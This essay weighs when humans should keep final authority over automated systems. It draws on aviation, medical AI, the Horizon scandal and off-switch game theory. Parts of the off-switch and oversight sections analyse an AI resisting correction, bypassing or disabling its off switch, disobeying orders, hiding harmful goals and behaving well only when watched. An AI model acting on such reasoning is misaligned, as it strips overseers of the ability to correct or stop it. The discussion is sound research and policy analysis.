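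In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. TCAS was known to be fallible. At Überlingen it failed to reverse its advisories when the Tupolev kept descending, a weakness that a later version addressed. But the rule took authority only from the controller, because a pilot still flies the manoeuvre and can refuse it on safety grounds.

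### Diagnosis without a doctor

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first authorised device to reach a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it at ten primary-care sites, with 819 patients in the final analysis. The program detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The preset targets were 85% and 82.5%.

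The program therefore misses about one case in eight, and the FDA authorised it anyway, with conditions. It is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Pregnant women, whose disease can progress quickly, and people who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss should not use it. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the rest return for screening in a year. The repeat screening makes a miss less serious, though the program may miss the disease in the same eye again. Many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, so for them the realistic alternative to the program is no screening.

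In a more recent case, hospitals in England withdrew a human check after a trial period. DERM, a program made by Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on 14,500 cases at two National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, where DERM detected at least 95% of melanomas, the most dangerous common skin cancer. *Steps Towards Safely Deploying the World’s First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas) describes a service that worked with an AI provider for two years before letting the program work autonomously in December 2024. Over the next 10,737 cases, it caught 97.3% of skin cancers and correctly cleared 74% of benign lesions.

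NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the NHS, conditionally recommended DERM for three years in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, a hospital should consider starting with a "second read", in which a health professional also reviews the case. The hospital can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". If DERM then labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist seeing the case. NHS England expects this to happen in around 30% of cases.

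This is close to what the comparative view recommends, but NHS England gives no error rate at which a hospital should drop the second read. "Local confidence" is mostly about how staff use the program. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* mentions taking good photographs and applying the rules on which lesions to exclude. The company estimates that keeping the second read would use about 900 dermatologist appointments per 10,000 referrals. It has an interest in that figure, but people with cancer do lose out if those appointments would otherwise go to them.

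A dermatologist still reviews every lesion that DERM labels cancerous or pre-cancerous, so people check its false alarms but not its misses, which are more dangerous. Autonomous use depends heavily on those misses being rare, and the evidence that they are is good, though weaker than the headline figures suggest. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* found that, over three months at a hospital in the North West of England, DERM detected 95.3% of cancers and dermatologists detected 88.5%. DERM also raised more false alarms. When it indicated cancer, it was right 46.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the dermatologists.

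EMJ's *The World's First Autonomous AI Skin Cancer Detector Approved for Use* reports 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. The 99.8% is less impressive than it sounds because only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, so a program that called every lesion benign would be right 94% of the time. Missing outcomes are also a problem, since the 2023 study had confirmed results for only 8,571 lesions. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) criticized the study, and the study team's *Response* concedes that they were partly right about patients dropping out of the data but denies that this substantially undermined the results.

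NHS England keeps the second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years. DERM seems to perform about as well for them, but it has assessed few cancers in these groups. Even a program that misses 14% of cancers would catch 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. A human check can therefore be worth keeping because nobody knows the machine's error rate well enough, even if the rate turns out to be low. More data would remove this reason for the check.

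Utah has a similar plan for prescriptions but has not yet carried it out. The chatbot Doctronic can renew about 190 common drugs, and doctors review its decisions for the first 250 patients before any renewal reaches a pharmacy. Healthesystems says doctors will next review decisions for another 1,000 patients retrospectively, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample. Random checks would follow, but seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. Reviewers had agreed with 91% of the renewals that the program recommended and considered 31% of its refusals overly cautious.

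These reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and agreement between a doctor and a program does not show that either is right. The plan also measures each phase by the number of patients, so a phase can end without the error rate reaching any particular level. The state does use the comparative standard elsewhere. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the program should need access to a patient's health record, and compares that access with the information human prescribers routinely have. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme because of side effects and drug interactions.

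### The 737 MAX and errors that averages hide

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, show what can happen when a machine is hard to overrule. Software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor was wrong. Pilots could counter the movement with a switch, but MCAS started again seconds after they released it. They could also cut power to the motor that moved the tail, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual.

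The evening before the first crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same plane, cut the power and landed safely. The crew in the second crash also cut the power, but at the speed they were flying, they could not turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

This is a good argument for an override that works. But Boeing was already relying on human oversight. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within seconds. The redesign gave pilots more authority by limiting how far MCAS could move the tail. It also added a machine check. The software now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree.

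MCAS would have had a very low average error rate, since most flights never had the fault. The comparative view can allow for this by weighting errors by the harm they do, but rare disasters are very hard to measure in advance. To be 95% confident that a disaster happens less than once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs about 300,000 uses without one. The retinal trial, with 819 patients, could estimate how often the program misses common disease, but it was far too small to rule out a fault that blinds one patient in 50,000.

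Danish studies of chest X-rays give mixed evidence on whether programs make more serious mistakes than radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a program that was reliable on the most serious cases. It flagged 99.8% of critically abnormal scans, missing only one, while radiologists' reports flagged 93.5%. In another study, covered in RSNA's *Using AI to exclude pathology on X-rays*, the program's mistakes were on average more clinically serious than the radiologists'. If that program missed as many abnormal scans as radiologists do, patients would be worse off, so a hospital should require it to miss fewer.

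### Why people forgive machines less

The public may demand more of machines than of people. In their 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked volunteers to bet on forecasts from either a person or an algorithm. Volunteers who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. In a 2019 survey of 499 people, Peng Liu and colleagues found that respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if the cars were four to five times as safe as human drivers.

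The pattern is not universal. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. In a later paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that volunteers were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting a person make the final decision might therefore help an accurate machine gain acceptance, even if the person's changes don't improve accuracy.

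Some extra caution is reasonable, because the machine's true error rate may be higher than measured and one faulty software update could affect every car at once. But waiting can also lead to avoidable deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared the two policies in *The Enemy of Good* in 2017. In most of their scenarios, allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Even people who demand a fivefold improvement would accept an error rate above zero, so their standard would postpone the handover from people to machines but gives no reason to rule it out forever.

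### Decisions without a right answer

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), deny that it makes sense to compare human and machine decisions in many cases that involve judging people. They write that this is like comparing apples and oranges, "not rotten apples to fresh ones". They argue that machines give more weight to what can be quantified, and cannot currently make the moral and emotional judgements that such decisions require. Their main concern is decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on individuals, such as hiring, lending and criminal sentencing. They accept that accuracy is what matters for landing a plane.

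The question of whether a defendant committed the crime has a correct answer, but how long the sentence should be depends on what punishment is for. A program might predict reoffending well without settling how much the risk of reoffending should affect the sentence. Even the prediction is hard to score, because the sentence affects what the person does afterwards. Debevoise & Plimpton similarly note that a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. They correctly infer from this difficulty that the human is not automatically right, while Solove and Matsumi correctly infer from it that a lower error rate does not make the machine better.

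Solove and Matsumi also argue that human inconsistency has some value, because a biased program can disadvantage the same people everywhere, while a biased judge affects only the defendants in one courtroom. But a single repair can also correct a program's bias everywhere. Inzlicht cites a healthcare algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because it used past spending as a measure of illness. Researchers identified the cause and largely removed the bias by changing the measure. Correcting thousands of separate doctors this way is hard. Inconsistency also harms the defendants who get a harsh judge.

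The claim about what machines cannot do is the least secure part of the argument because it depends partly on the technology of 2024, while the claim that some decisions have no answer key doesn't depend on that technology. For those decisions, comparing error rates cannot show either that a machine should take over or that a person should sign off its recommendation. Solove and Matsumi themselves cite evidence that people defer to algorithms and overrule them in the wrong places. If a person is there to exercise moral judgement, they need to consider the case properly rather than give a quick approval at the end.

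## The case that final authority does not depend on error rates

Suppose someone builds a machine that makes fewer errors than any person at every task with a checkable answer. On the comparative view, people should then leave most of those tasks to it, except where their checking still improves the result. But two arguments for human authority would still apply. The first is that somebody has to decide what the machine is for and take responsibility for what it does. The second is that the machine may have the wrong aims, even if it is extremely good at achieving them.

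### Who decides what the machine is for

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, make the argument from responsibility for AI systems that serve human purposes. Each such system has a principal, the person or institution with the authority to set its goal. It also has beneficiaries, whose interests it should serve. A hospital might be the principal of a program that sorts patients by urgency, while the patients are its beneficiaries. The argument runs roughly as follows:

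1. A system serves human purposes only if the standard it pursues traces back to someone entitled to set it.
2. Carrying out a task, and checking the result against the standard, are functions. A machine can take them over once people have validated that it performs them well.
3. Setting or changing the standard takes authority, which people confer under the rules of an institution. Skill does not confer it.
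4. So machines can do the work and the checking, but people or institutions must authorise the goal and any change to it.

Step 3 matters most, and it also applies to people. An outside accountant may know far better than a firm's finance director how the firm should spend its money, but that doesn't entitle the accountant to spend it, and neither would knowing even more. If this is right, no reduction in a model's error rate could give it authority over its own goals.

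Li and colleagues can answer the objection that institutions can confer authority on whomever they like. They allow people to delegate the application of a standard as long as the authority remains traceable to people or institutions, so a board could vote to let a model set the firm's payment policy if the board could take the power back. This requirement makes their conclusion fairly secure, but also close to true by definition, because a system whose goals nobody could revise would no longer count as serving human purposes in their sense. They also leave it to society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate, so a company could satisfy the whole argument while pursuing a terrible goal.

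The argument gives people much less to do than "a human must have the final say" suggests. Li and colleagues divide tasks into five tiers, and most of them need no human approval of individual outputs:

| Kind of task | Examples | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanically verifiable | Checking proofs, reconciling payments | Review the specification and the checking program beforehand |
| Statistically auditable | Recommendations, sorting online content | Design audits of samples |
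| Long and open-ended | Long-running AI agents, self-driving cars | Handle exceptions, with checks before irreversible actions |
| Goal-setting | Research agendas, policy goals | Choose the goal, with AI as an adviser |
| Formally accountable | Court rulings, medical sign-off | Sign the decision where the rules require an answerable person |

The invoice firm's work falls mostly in the top two rows. Its finance director might decide to pay small suppliers within 14 days, and the model could then identify which invoices are due. If a payment falls due on a Sunday, the model may need the director's preference for Friday or Monday. That preference clarifies an existing goal and could come from a policy manual. Delaying every payment to save cash would change the goal, so on this view the director has to authorise it, even if the model could predict the director's answer almost perfectly.

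The bottom row supports a human final say on particular decisions, but only "where governing rules require an answerable person". Because those rules must already exist, the row gives a legislature no reason to start requiring a doctor's signature on every diagnosis.

### Answering for the result

One possible reason is that somebody must be accountable. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish correcting errors from other roles a person might have in an automated decision, including justifying it, protecting the dignity of those affected and being accountable for it. They warn against carelessly adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses, because the combined system has problems of its own. A person who is good at explaining decisions to the public may be bad at spotting errors.

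Accountability does not always require anyone to approve the output. Li and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, but the passenger could still hold the airline to account, because it had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and had the money to compensate him.

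When a system causes a death, the public may want a named person to bear responsibility, because a company can't go to prison and damages may be a poor remedy. That person could be whoever decided to deploy the system or whoever ignored reports that it was failing, and neither has to review each output.

### The right to contest a decision

Responsibility also involves giving people a way to dispute decisions that harm them. Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in 1999, shows how much this matters. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches, were liable for money missing from their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as proof of theft or false accounting. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that more than 1,000 people faced prosecution and more than 10,000 are seeking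 redress. According to The Independent, the wrongful convictions continued until 2015. The chairman of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, saw "a real possibility" that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The losses it showed could be "illusory rather than real", yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that [Horizon's] data was always accurate".

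The law made this fiction hard to challenge. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how the law changed in England and Wales. Under a 1984 statute, anyone who relied on a computer document in court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the provision, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. If a defendant can show that it may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it was working, but a sub-postmaster who could not see the software's fault records had little chance of showing this. In January 2025 the government asked for views on whether the presumption was still suitable, for AI as well as for accounting programs.

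People had the final say throughout the Horizon cases. Post Office staff decided to prosecute, and judges, magistrates and juries decided who was guilty. The cases are therefore a poor argument for simply giving a person final authority. The people with authority trusted the software's accounts over the word of the accused, who could not obtain the evidence that would have persuaded them.

A low error rate would not have removed this need. A network of 10,000 branches that each close their accounts monthly would produce 120,000 accounts a year. If the software invented a shortfall in one account in 10,000, it would produce 12 false shortfalls a year. If thefts caused another 24, a third of the people under suspicion would be innocent. A prosecutor could truthfully tell the jury that the software is right 99.99% of the time and still badly mislead them. Even if the software were ten times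 as accurate, about one suspect in 21 would be innocent.

Giving people a right to contest decisions takes far less work than having a human approve every output, because the work depends on how many people object. The 36 suspects need access to the software's records and an independent investigation, but nobody needs to approve the other 119,964 accounts. It is less clear that a person must conduct the investigation, since another program might be better at finding the fault. But someone facing ruin may reasonably want to put their case to a person who can be persuaded and must defend the verdict. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention, and to contest the result, in many of the automated decisions it permits.

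Even if a machine never erred, so that an appeal would never change the outcome, people might still owe the accused an explanation and a hearing. This reason for human involvement does not depend on error rates, but it supports a hearing for those who want one, not a human veto over every decision.

### When the responsible person has no control

Putting a human in charge can also make responsibility less fair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure despite having little control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the company behind it. Li and colleagues warn that operators could end up in this position if they lack adequate evidence, time and powers.

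The sub-postmasters were in much the same position. They answered for the balance that Horizon showed, but they could not inspect or repair the software that calculated it.

A harder case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver, who was there to take over if necessary, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have watched the road and braked, but Uber had given her the job of watching software that seldom needed help, and had removed a machine check that might have compensated for her inattention.

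Suppose the director of the invoice firm gives the clerk one eight-hour day each month to sign off all 100,000 fields, which leaves less than 0.3 seconds per field. The firm could then show an auditor that a named human had approved every entry, and could discipline the clerk when a payment went to the wrong account. But suppliers would be no safer, and the director would be harder to blame.

The argument from responsibility survives this objection, but the objection limits who can bear that responsibility. Li and colleagues hold that responsibility must match actual control and authority. By that standard the director, who can change the schedule, buy a better model or stop using the current one, is a much better candidate than the clerk. A sign-off makes sense if the signer has time to examine the case and can refuse without penalty. When there are too many cases for that, it is more honest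 to hold the institution responsible and drop the signature.

### The off-switch game

Authority over a system's goals is of little use if the system doesn't respond to it. Li and colleagues leave open whether an authorised change of goal will take effect once a system is running. The argument about aims starts from the worry that a capable machine might resist correction. It could do so even without an instinct for self-preservation, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the machine is switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead.

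Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse when a robot would do better to leave its off switch alone. The robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what the human wants. It is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, which is positive if the action is good for her and negative if it is bad. The robot does not know *U*, but it knows how likely the different values are. It has three options:

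- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The expected value is E[*U*], the average of *U* over all the possibilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

If the human is a perfect judge, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring therefore yields *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(*U*, 0). This is never less than *U* and never less than 0, so the same is true of the averages:

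E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring to a perfect judge is therefore at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, because the robot learns from her decision. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, because the judge blocks the action when it would be harmful.

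The result requires the human to be better than the robot only at judging whether the outcome is good for her. The robot might predict the weather, drive and do arithmetic far more accurately than she can. Even a robot that knew her preferences exactly could benefit from a switch if she knew a fact about the world that it lacked.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If its estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 10, deferring to a perfect judge is worth about 2.3 more than acting. With a standard deviation of 2, the advantage is about 0.02. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring, and expects to do worse by deferring if it thinks the human might make a mistake.

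### A judge who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's purpose is clear and the child can't tell good driving from bad.

To see how good a judge has to be, suppose that she gets it wrong with probability *ε* whether the action is good or harmful. Let *p* be the chance of harm, *G* the gain from a good action and *L* the loss from a harmful one. The expected values are:

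- acting: (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*
- deferring: (1 − *ε*)(1 − *p*)*G* − *εpL*

Deferring beats acting when

*ε* < *pL* / [(1 − *p*)*G* + *pL*]

In the example above, acting is worth 4 and deferring is worth 9 − 14*ε*, so the judge must err less than 5/14 of the time, or about 36%. If harm becomes less likely and the payoffs stay the same, the judge has to be much better:

| Chance of harm | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring is still better |
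|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | about 36% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | about 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 9.99 | about 0.5% |

Doubt about a machine's aims can justify human authority over it even if it never fails at its task. But this justification still depends on how often the machine would do something that people would reject on reflection, and on how often the human judge is wrong. If the first rate falls far enough and the second does not, having the machine defer to the human makes things worse, because the human has few harmful actions to stop and many good ones to block by mistake.

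When the possible loss is large enough, forbidding an action can be better than deferring to a judge. If the harmful outcome in the 1% case is worth −5,000 instead of −50, the action has a negative expected value, so the robot should compare deferring with not acting. A judge who errs more than about 17% of the time is worse than a rule that forbids the action. A ban seems right for actions like releasing an engineered virus, where neither the machine's confidence nor a hurried human approval would be good enough.

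People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" human, who allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/*β*</sup>)

where *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and *β* measures how error-prone she is. With *β* = 10, she wrongly allows an action worth −50 only 0.7% of the time, but wrongly stops an action worth +10 about 27% of the time. If the chance of harm is 10%, deferring to her is worth about 6.5, better than the 4 from acting. If it is 1%, deferring is worth about 7.2, well below the 9.4 from acting. She is excellent at preventing disasters, and still does more harm than good because she blocks so many useful actions.

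For a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve, they derive the advantage of deferring as

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *μ* and *σ*² are the average and variance of the robot's estimate, *π*′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her interventions depending on what she wants, and the second is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random. The robot benefits from deferring when it is unsure and she responds to the value of the action.

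Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what its owner wants, because it would then defer about everything and accomplish very little. This loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need to balance uncertainty and usefulness. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference and the robot learns from it. Uncertainty is again necessary, but not sufficient, for the robot to keep its off switch when the human is not fully rational.

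The original game also has only one round, and the robot can learn more only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. This limitation is serious because a modern AI model can read vast amounts about human preferences.

Another difficulty is that the robot does the calculation, and its estimates may be wrong. Suppose it estimates the chance of harm at 1%, the real chance is 10%, and the judge errs 20% of the time. By the robot's figures, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring about 7.8, so it bypasses the judge. By the true figures, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6.2. The robot has reasoned correctly from a mistaken estimate of its own chance of causing harm, which is when people would most want the switch to work.

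### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem over a series of orders. At each step, a human orders an action, and the robot can obey or do something else. The human knows what she values but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot estimates her preferences from her past orders and chooses the action that best fits the estimate.

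If the robot's model of the human is right, blind obedience leads to worse results. The paper proves that the best possible robot does at least as well as an obedient one in every round, and that it is always obedient only if the human never errs. As the robot learns, it comes to follow the human's orders only when they are the best available. An obedient robot can never do better than the person giving the orders. In the long run, a more error-prone human benefits more from a disobedient robot, although the robot takes longer to learn from her orders.

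The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot that was missing relevant features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than an obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend models with too many features over models with too few.

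For instance, the invoice firm might have a payment program that accounts for early-payment discounts and late fees but does not model fraud. The director suspects that a supplier is fake and orders the program to hold a payment. The program's model includes no possible reason for that order, so the program classifies it as a mistake and pays. The better the program is at calculating discounts, the higher the probability it will assign to the director being wrong. Testing the program on ordinary invoices would not reveal the problem, because it could make no errors on them.

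Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect such gaps. Their robot infers the preferences that make the human's orders most likely. If its model is good, a robot that has seen only one order will nearly always agree with that order. The robot can therefore obey for a trial period and check whether it would have agreed with each order if it had seen only that one. If it often would have disagreed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. A trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did not worsen long-run results when none were.

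The proofs and simulations cover simple settings in which a fixed formula describes what the human wants, whereas real people change their minds and contradict themselves. Still, it is plausible that obedience protects people when a machine misunderstands what they want, but gives up some of the good the machine could do. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

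### Oversight for the present phase

The AI developer Anthropic has adopted a similar position. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its AI model Claude, asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, generally even above its other ethical values. Anthropic explains in its announcement that it set this priority because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, not because safety is ultimately more important than ethics. Humans can't yet verify whether a model's values and abilities are good enough to trust its judgement, and the model may not be aware of its own flaws.

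The constitution compares four possibilities:

| | The model accepts oversight | The model resists oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Good values** | People lose a little value | Things may well go fine, but only by luck |
| **Bad values** | People can avert a disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

Oversight is worth having when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*c*, where *p* is the probability that a model has bad values, *D* is the harm that oversight would then prevent, and *c* is the good lost by restricting a model with good values. If *D* is 1,000 times *c*, this holds while *p* is above about 0.1%. The argument depends on oversight preventing the harm and on the restriction losing little good. The loss could become large if good models were able to do much more good by acting alone.

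Under this kind of oversight, Claude may object to orders and refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid being corrected or shut down. When those who instruct Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Critics can fairly point out that the company is giving authority to itself. Anthropic acknowledges that a fully obedient AI would be dangerous because its conduct would depend on the goodness of whoever controlled it.

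Anthropic also does not want Claude's acceptance of oversight to depend on Claude agreeing with the argument for it. This addresses the problem of the overconfident robot, which keeps its off switch only when it estimates that doing so is better. A model with subtly flawed values might find a flaw in the argument, or mistakenly think it had found one.

The constitution ties this priority to the current period of AI development. Anthropic says there that it does not hold "a belief that this is how things must remain in perpetuity", and that it expects the restrictions to loosen as research matures. It admits that it may be imposing controls it would regret if it could verify that Claude was trustworthy. Anthropic, which expects its models' abilities to match or exceed those of people, is arguing for human authority now but not for permanent authority.

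### What evidence could end the phase

Anthropic says that direct checks of a system's intentions and abilities, its track record, or both could justify more autonomy, but it does not set a threshold. A lower error rate on ordinary tasks would not be enough, since a model with bad aims could also do those tasks well.

Tests of whether auditors can find bad aims would be more useful. Researchers could train some models to have hidden harmful goals, mix them with normal models, and ask auditors who don't know which is which to identify them. If the auditors found all of 300 such models, the researchers could be 95% confident that the method misses fewer than about 1% of models of that kind. Suppose 10% of new models have flawed aims, and an audit catches 99% of them while wrongly failing 5% of the sound models. A model that passes then has about a 0.12% chance of having flawed aims. If such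 aims are what makes the action harmful in the +10 and −50 example, the highest tolerable error rate for a human judge falls from 36% to about 0.6%, which few people could achieve when judging complicated actions.

This reasoning works only if the planted goals are about as hard to find as those that arise by accident, and researchers would have to establish that separately. It also requires evidence from outside the system because, as Li and colleagues argue, a system's own records cannot always show whether its goal has drifted.

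A good track record would help most if it included chances to do harm without being caught, because a model that behaves well only when it expects someone to be watching will have an excellent record under supervision. Records of human overrides would also be evidence. The more often later investigation showed that people had been wrong to stop the machine, the weaker the case would be for keeping their authority over that kind of decision. Making actions easier to reverse would also weaken the case for requiring human approval, because a bad action would do less harm.

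The phase does not have to end everywhere at once. Anthropic expects trust to depend on the type of situation and the level of risk, so people might let a model send routine payments on its own long before they let it change its own training. People could also keep the power to stop a system after they stopped approving each action. Suppose operators mistakenly halt only one in 100,000 good actions and catch only 10% of harmful ones. With the payoffs used above, their power to stop the system is worth keeping if more than about one action in 50,000 is harmful. Below that rate, it does more harm than good. The break-even rate is higher if keeping trained people on duty is expensive.

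## How often people err in data entry, clerical work and accounting

Whether giving a person the final say makes a system more accurate depends partly on how often people are wrong. The invoice clerk's error rates are fictional, but researchers and auditors have measured real ones for many kinds of office work. These range from about four wrong fields in 10,000, for people typing in questionnaires, to errors on more than half of American tax returns. Some of the variation comes from the difficulty of the task, and a surprising amount comes from what the researchers chose to count.

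### Copying from forms and records

The largest collection of data-entry error rates comes from medical research, where staff transfer patient information into a study's database. For *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) gathered 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008, set aside nine outliers and pooled the rest. The journal version (Garza and colleagues, 2025) gives the same pooled rates.

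The comparison covered four methods. In single entry, one person types a structured form into the database. In double entry, two people do this independently and a third resolves any mismatches. In optical scanning, software reads the form. In abstraction, someone reads a patient's medical record, decides which parts answer the study's questions, and enters the answers.

| Method | Pooled error rate per field | Range across studies | 20-field records with at least one error |
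|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction from medical records | 6.57% | 0.7% to 27.8% | 74% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.02% to 3.6% | 14% |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.04% to 6.5% | 5.6% |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.04% to 0.33% | 2.8% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. For single entry, it is 1 − 0.9971²⁰, or about 5.6%.

Abstraction produces more than 20 times as many errors per field as single entry, probably because it takes judgement as well as typing. A chart may contain six blood-pressure readings, and the abstractor has to know which one to record for the study. Error rates for single entry also vary a lot. Some systems warn typists about an impossible value as soon as they type it, while others accept anything.

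The pooled error rate for single entry has a narrow 95% confidence interval, 0.24% to 0.35%, but the interval describes the average across studies. Error rates in the individual studies differ by a factor of more than 100, so an office can learn little from the interval about how often its own typists err.

The evidence is also fairly weak. Only eight of the papers had a comparison group, and most mentioned an error rate while reporting something else. Researchers with embarrassing rates have less reason to publish them, so Garza and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher. The papers also stop in 2008, before web-based data entry took over, so the optical scanning figure describes very old software.

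### How counting changes the rate

Two teams can report error rates for the same database that differ by a factor of two or more because they count differently. One team might count a date as wrong if it is a day out, while the other allows a few days' leeway. A program may copy one typed value into five places, which adds five fields to the denominator for one typed entry. Including blank fields tends to lower the error rate, because they are easy to get right.

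Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, report two error rates for a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal. Staff at 30 American sites abstracted about 1,800 cases, and the quality team checked more than 200 of them. The error rate was 1.04% when measured against all fields and 2.57% when measured against only the filled-in fields. For example, if staff make 104 errors on forms with 10,000 fields, of which 4,000 are filled in, the error rate is 1.04% of all fields or 2.6% of filled-in fields.

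Both rates are well below the pooled 6.57%. The staff had training and written instructions that listed where in the chart to look for each item, with second and third places to try if the first was empty. When a repeat abstraction exposed an ambiguous instruction, the team rewrote it. The pooled figure comes from other studies, which collected different information, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from these measures. It is still a reason not to treat "the human error rate" as a fixed number that machines have to beat, because people's error rates can also fall if someone measures them and fixes the causes.

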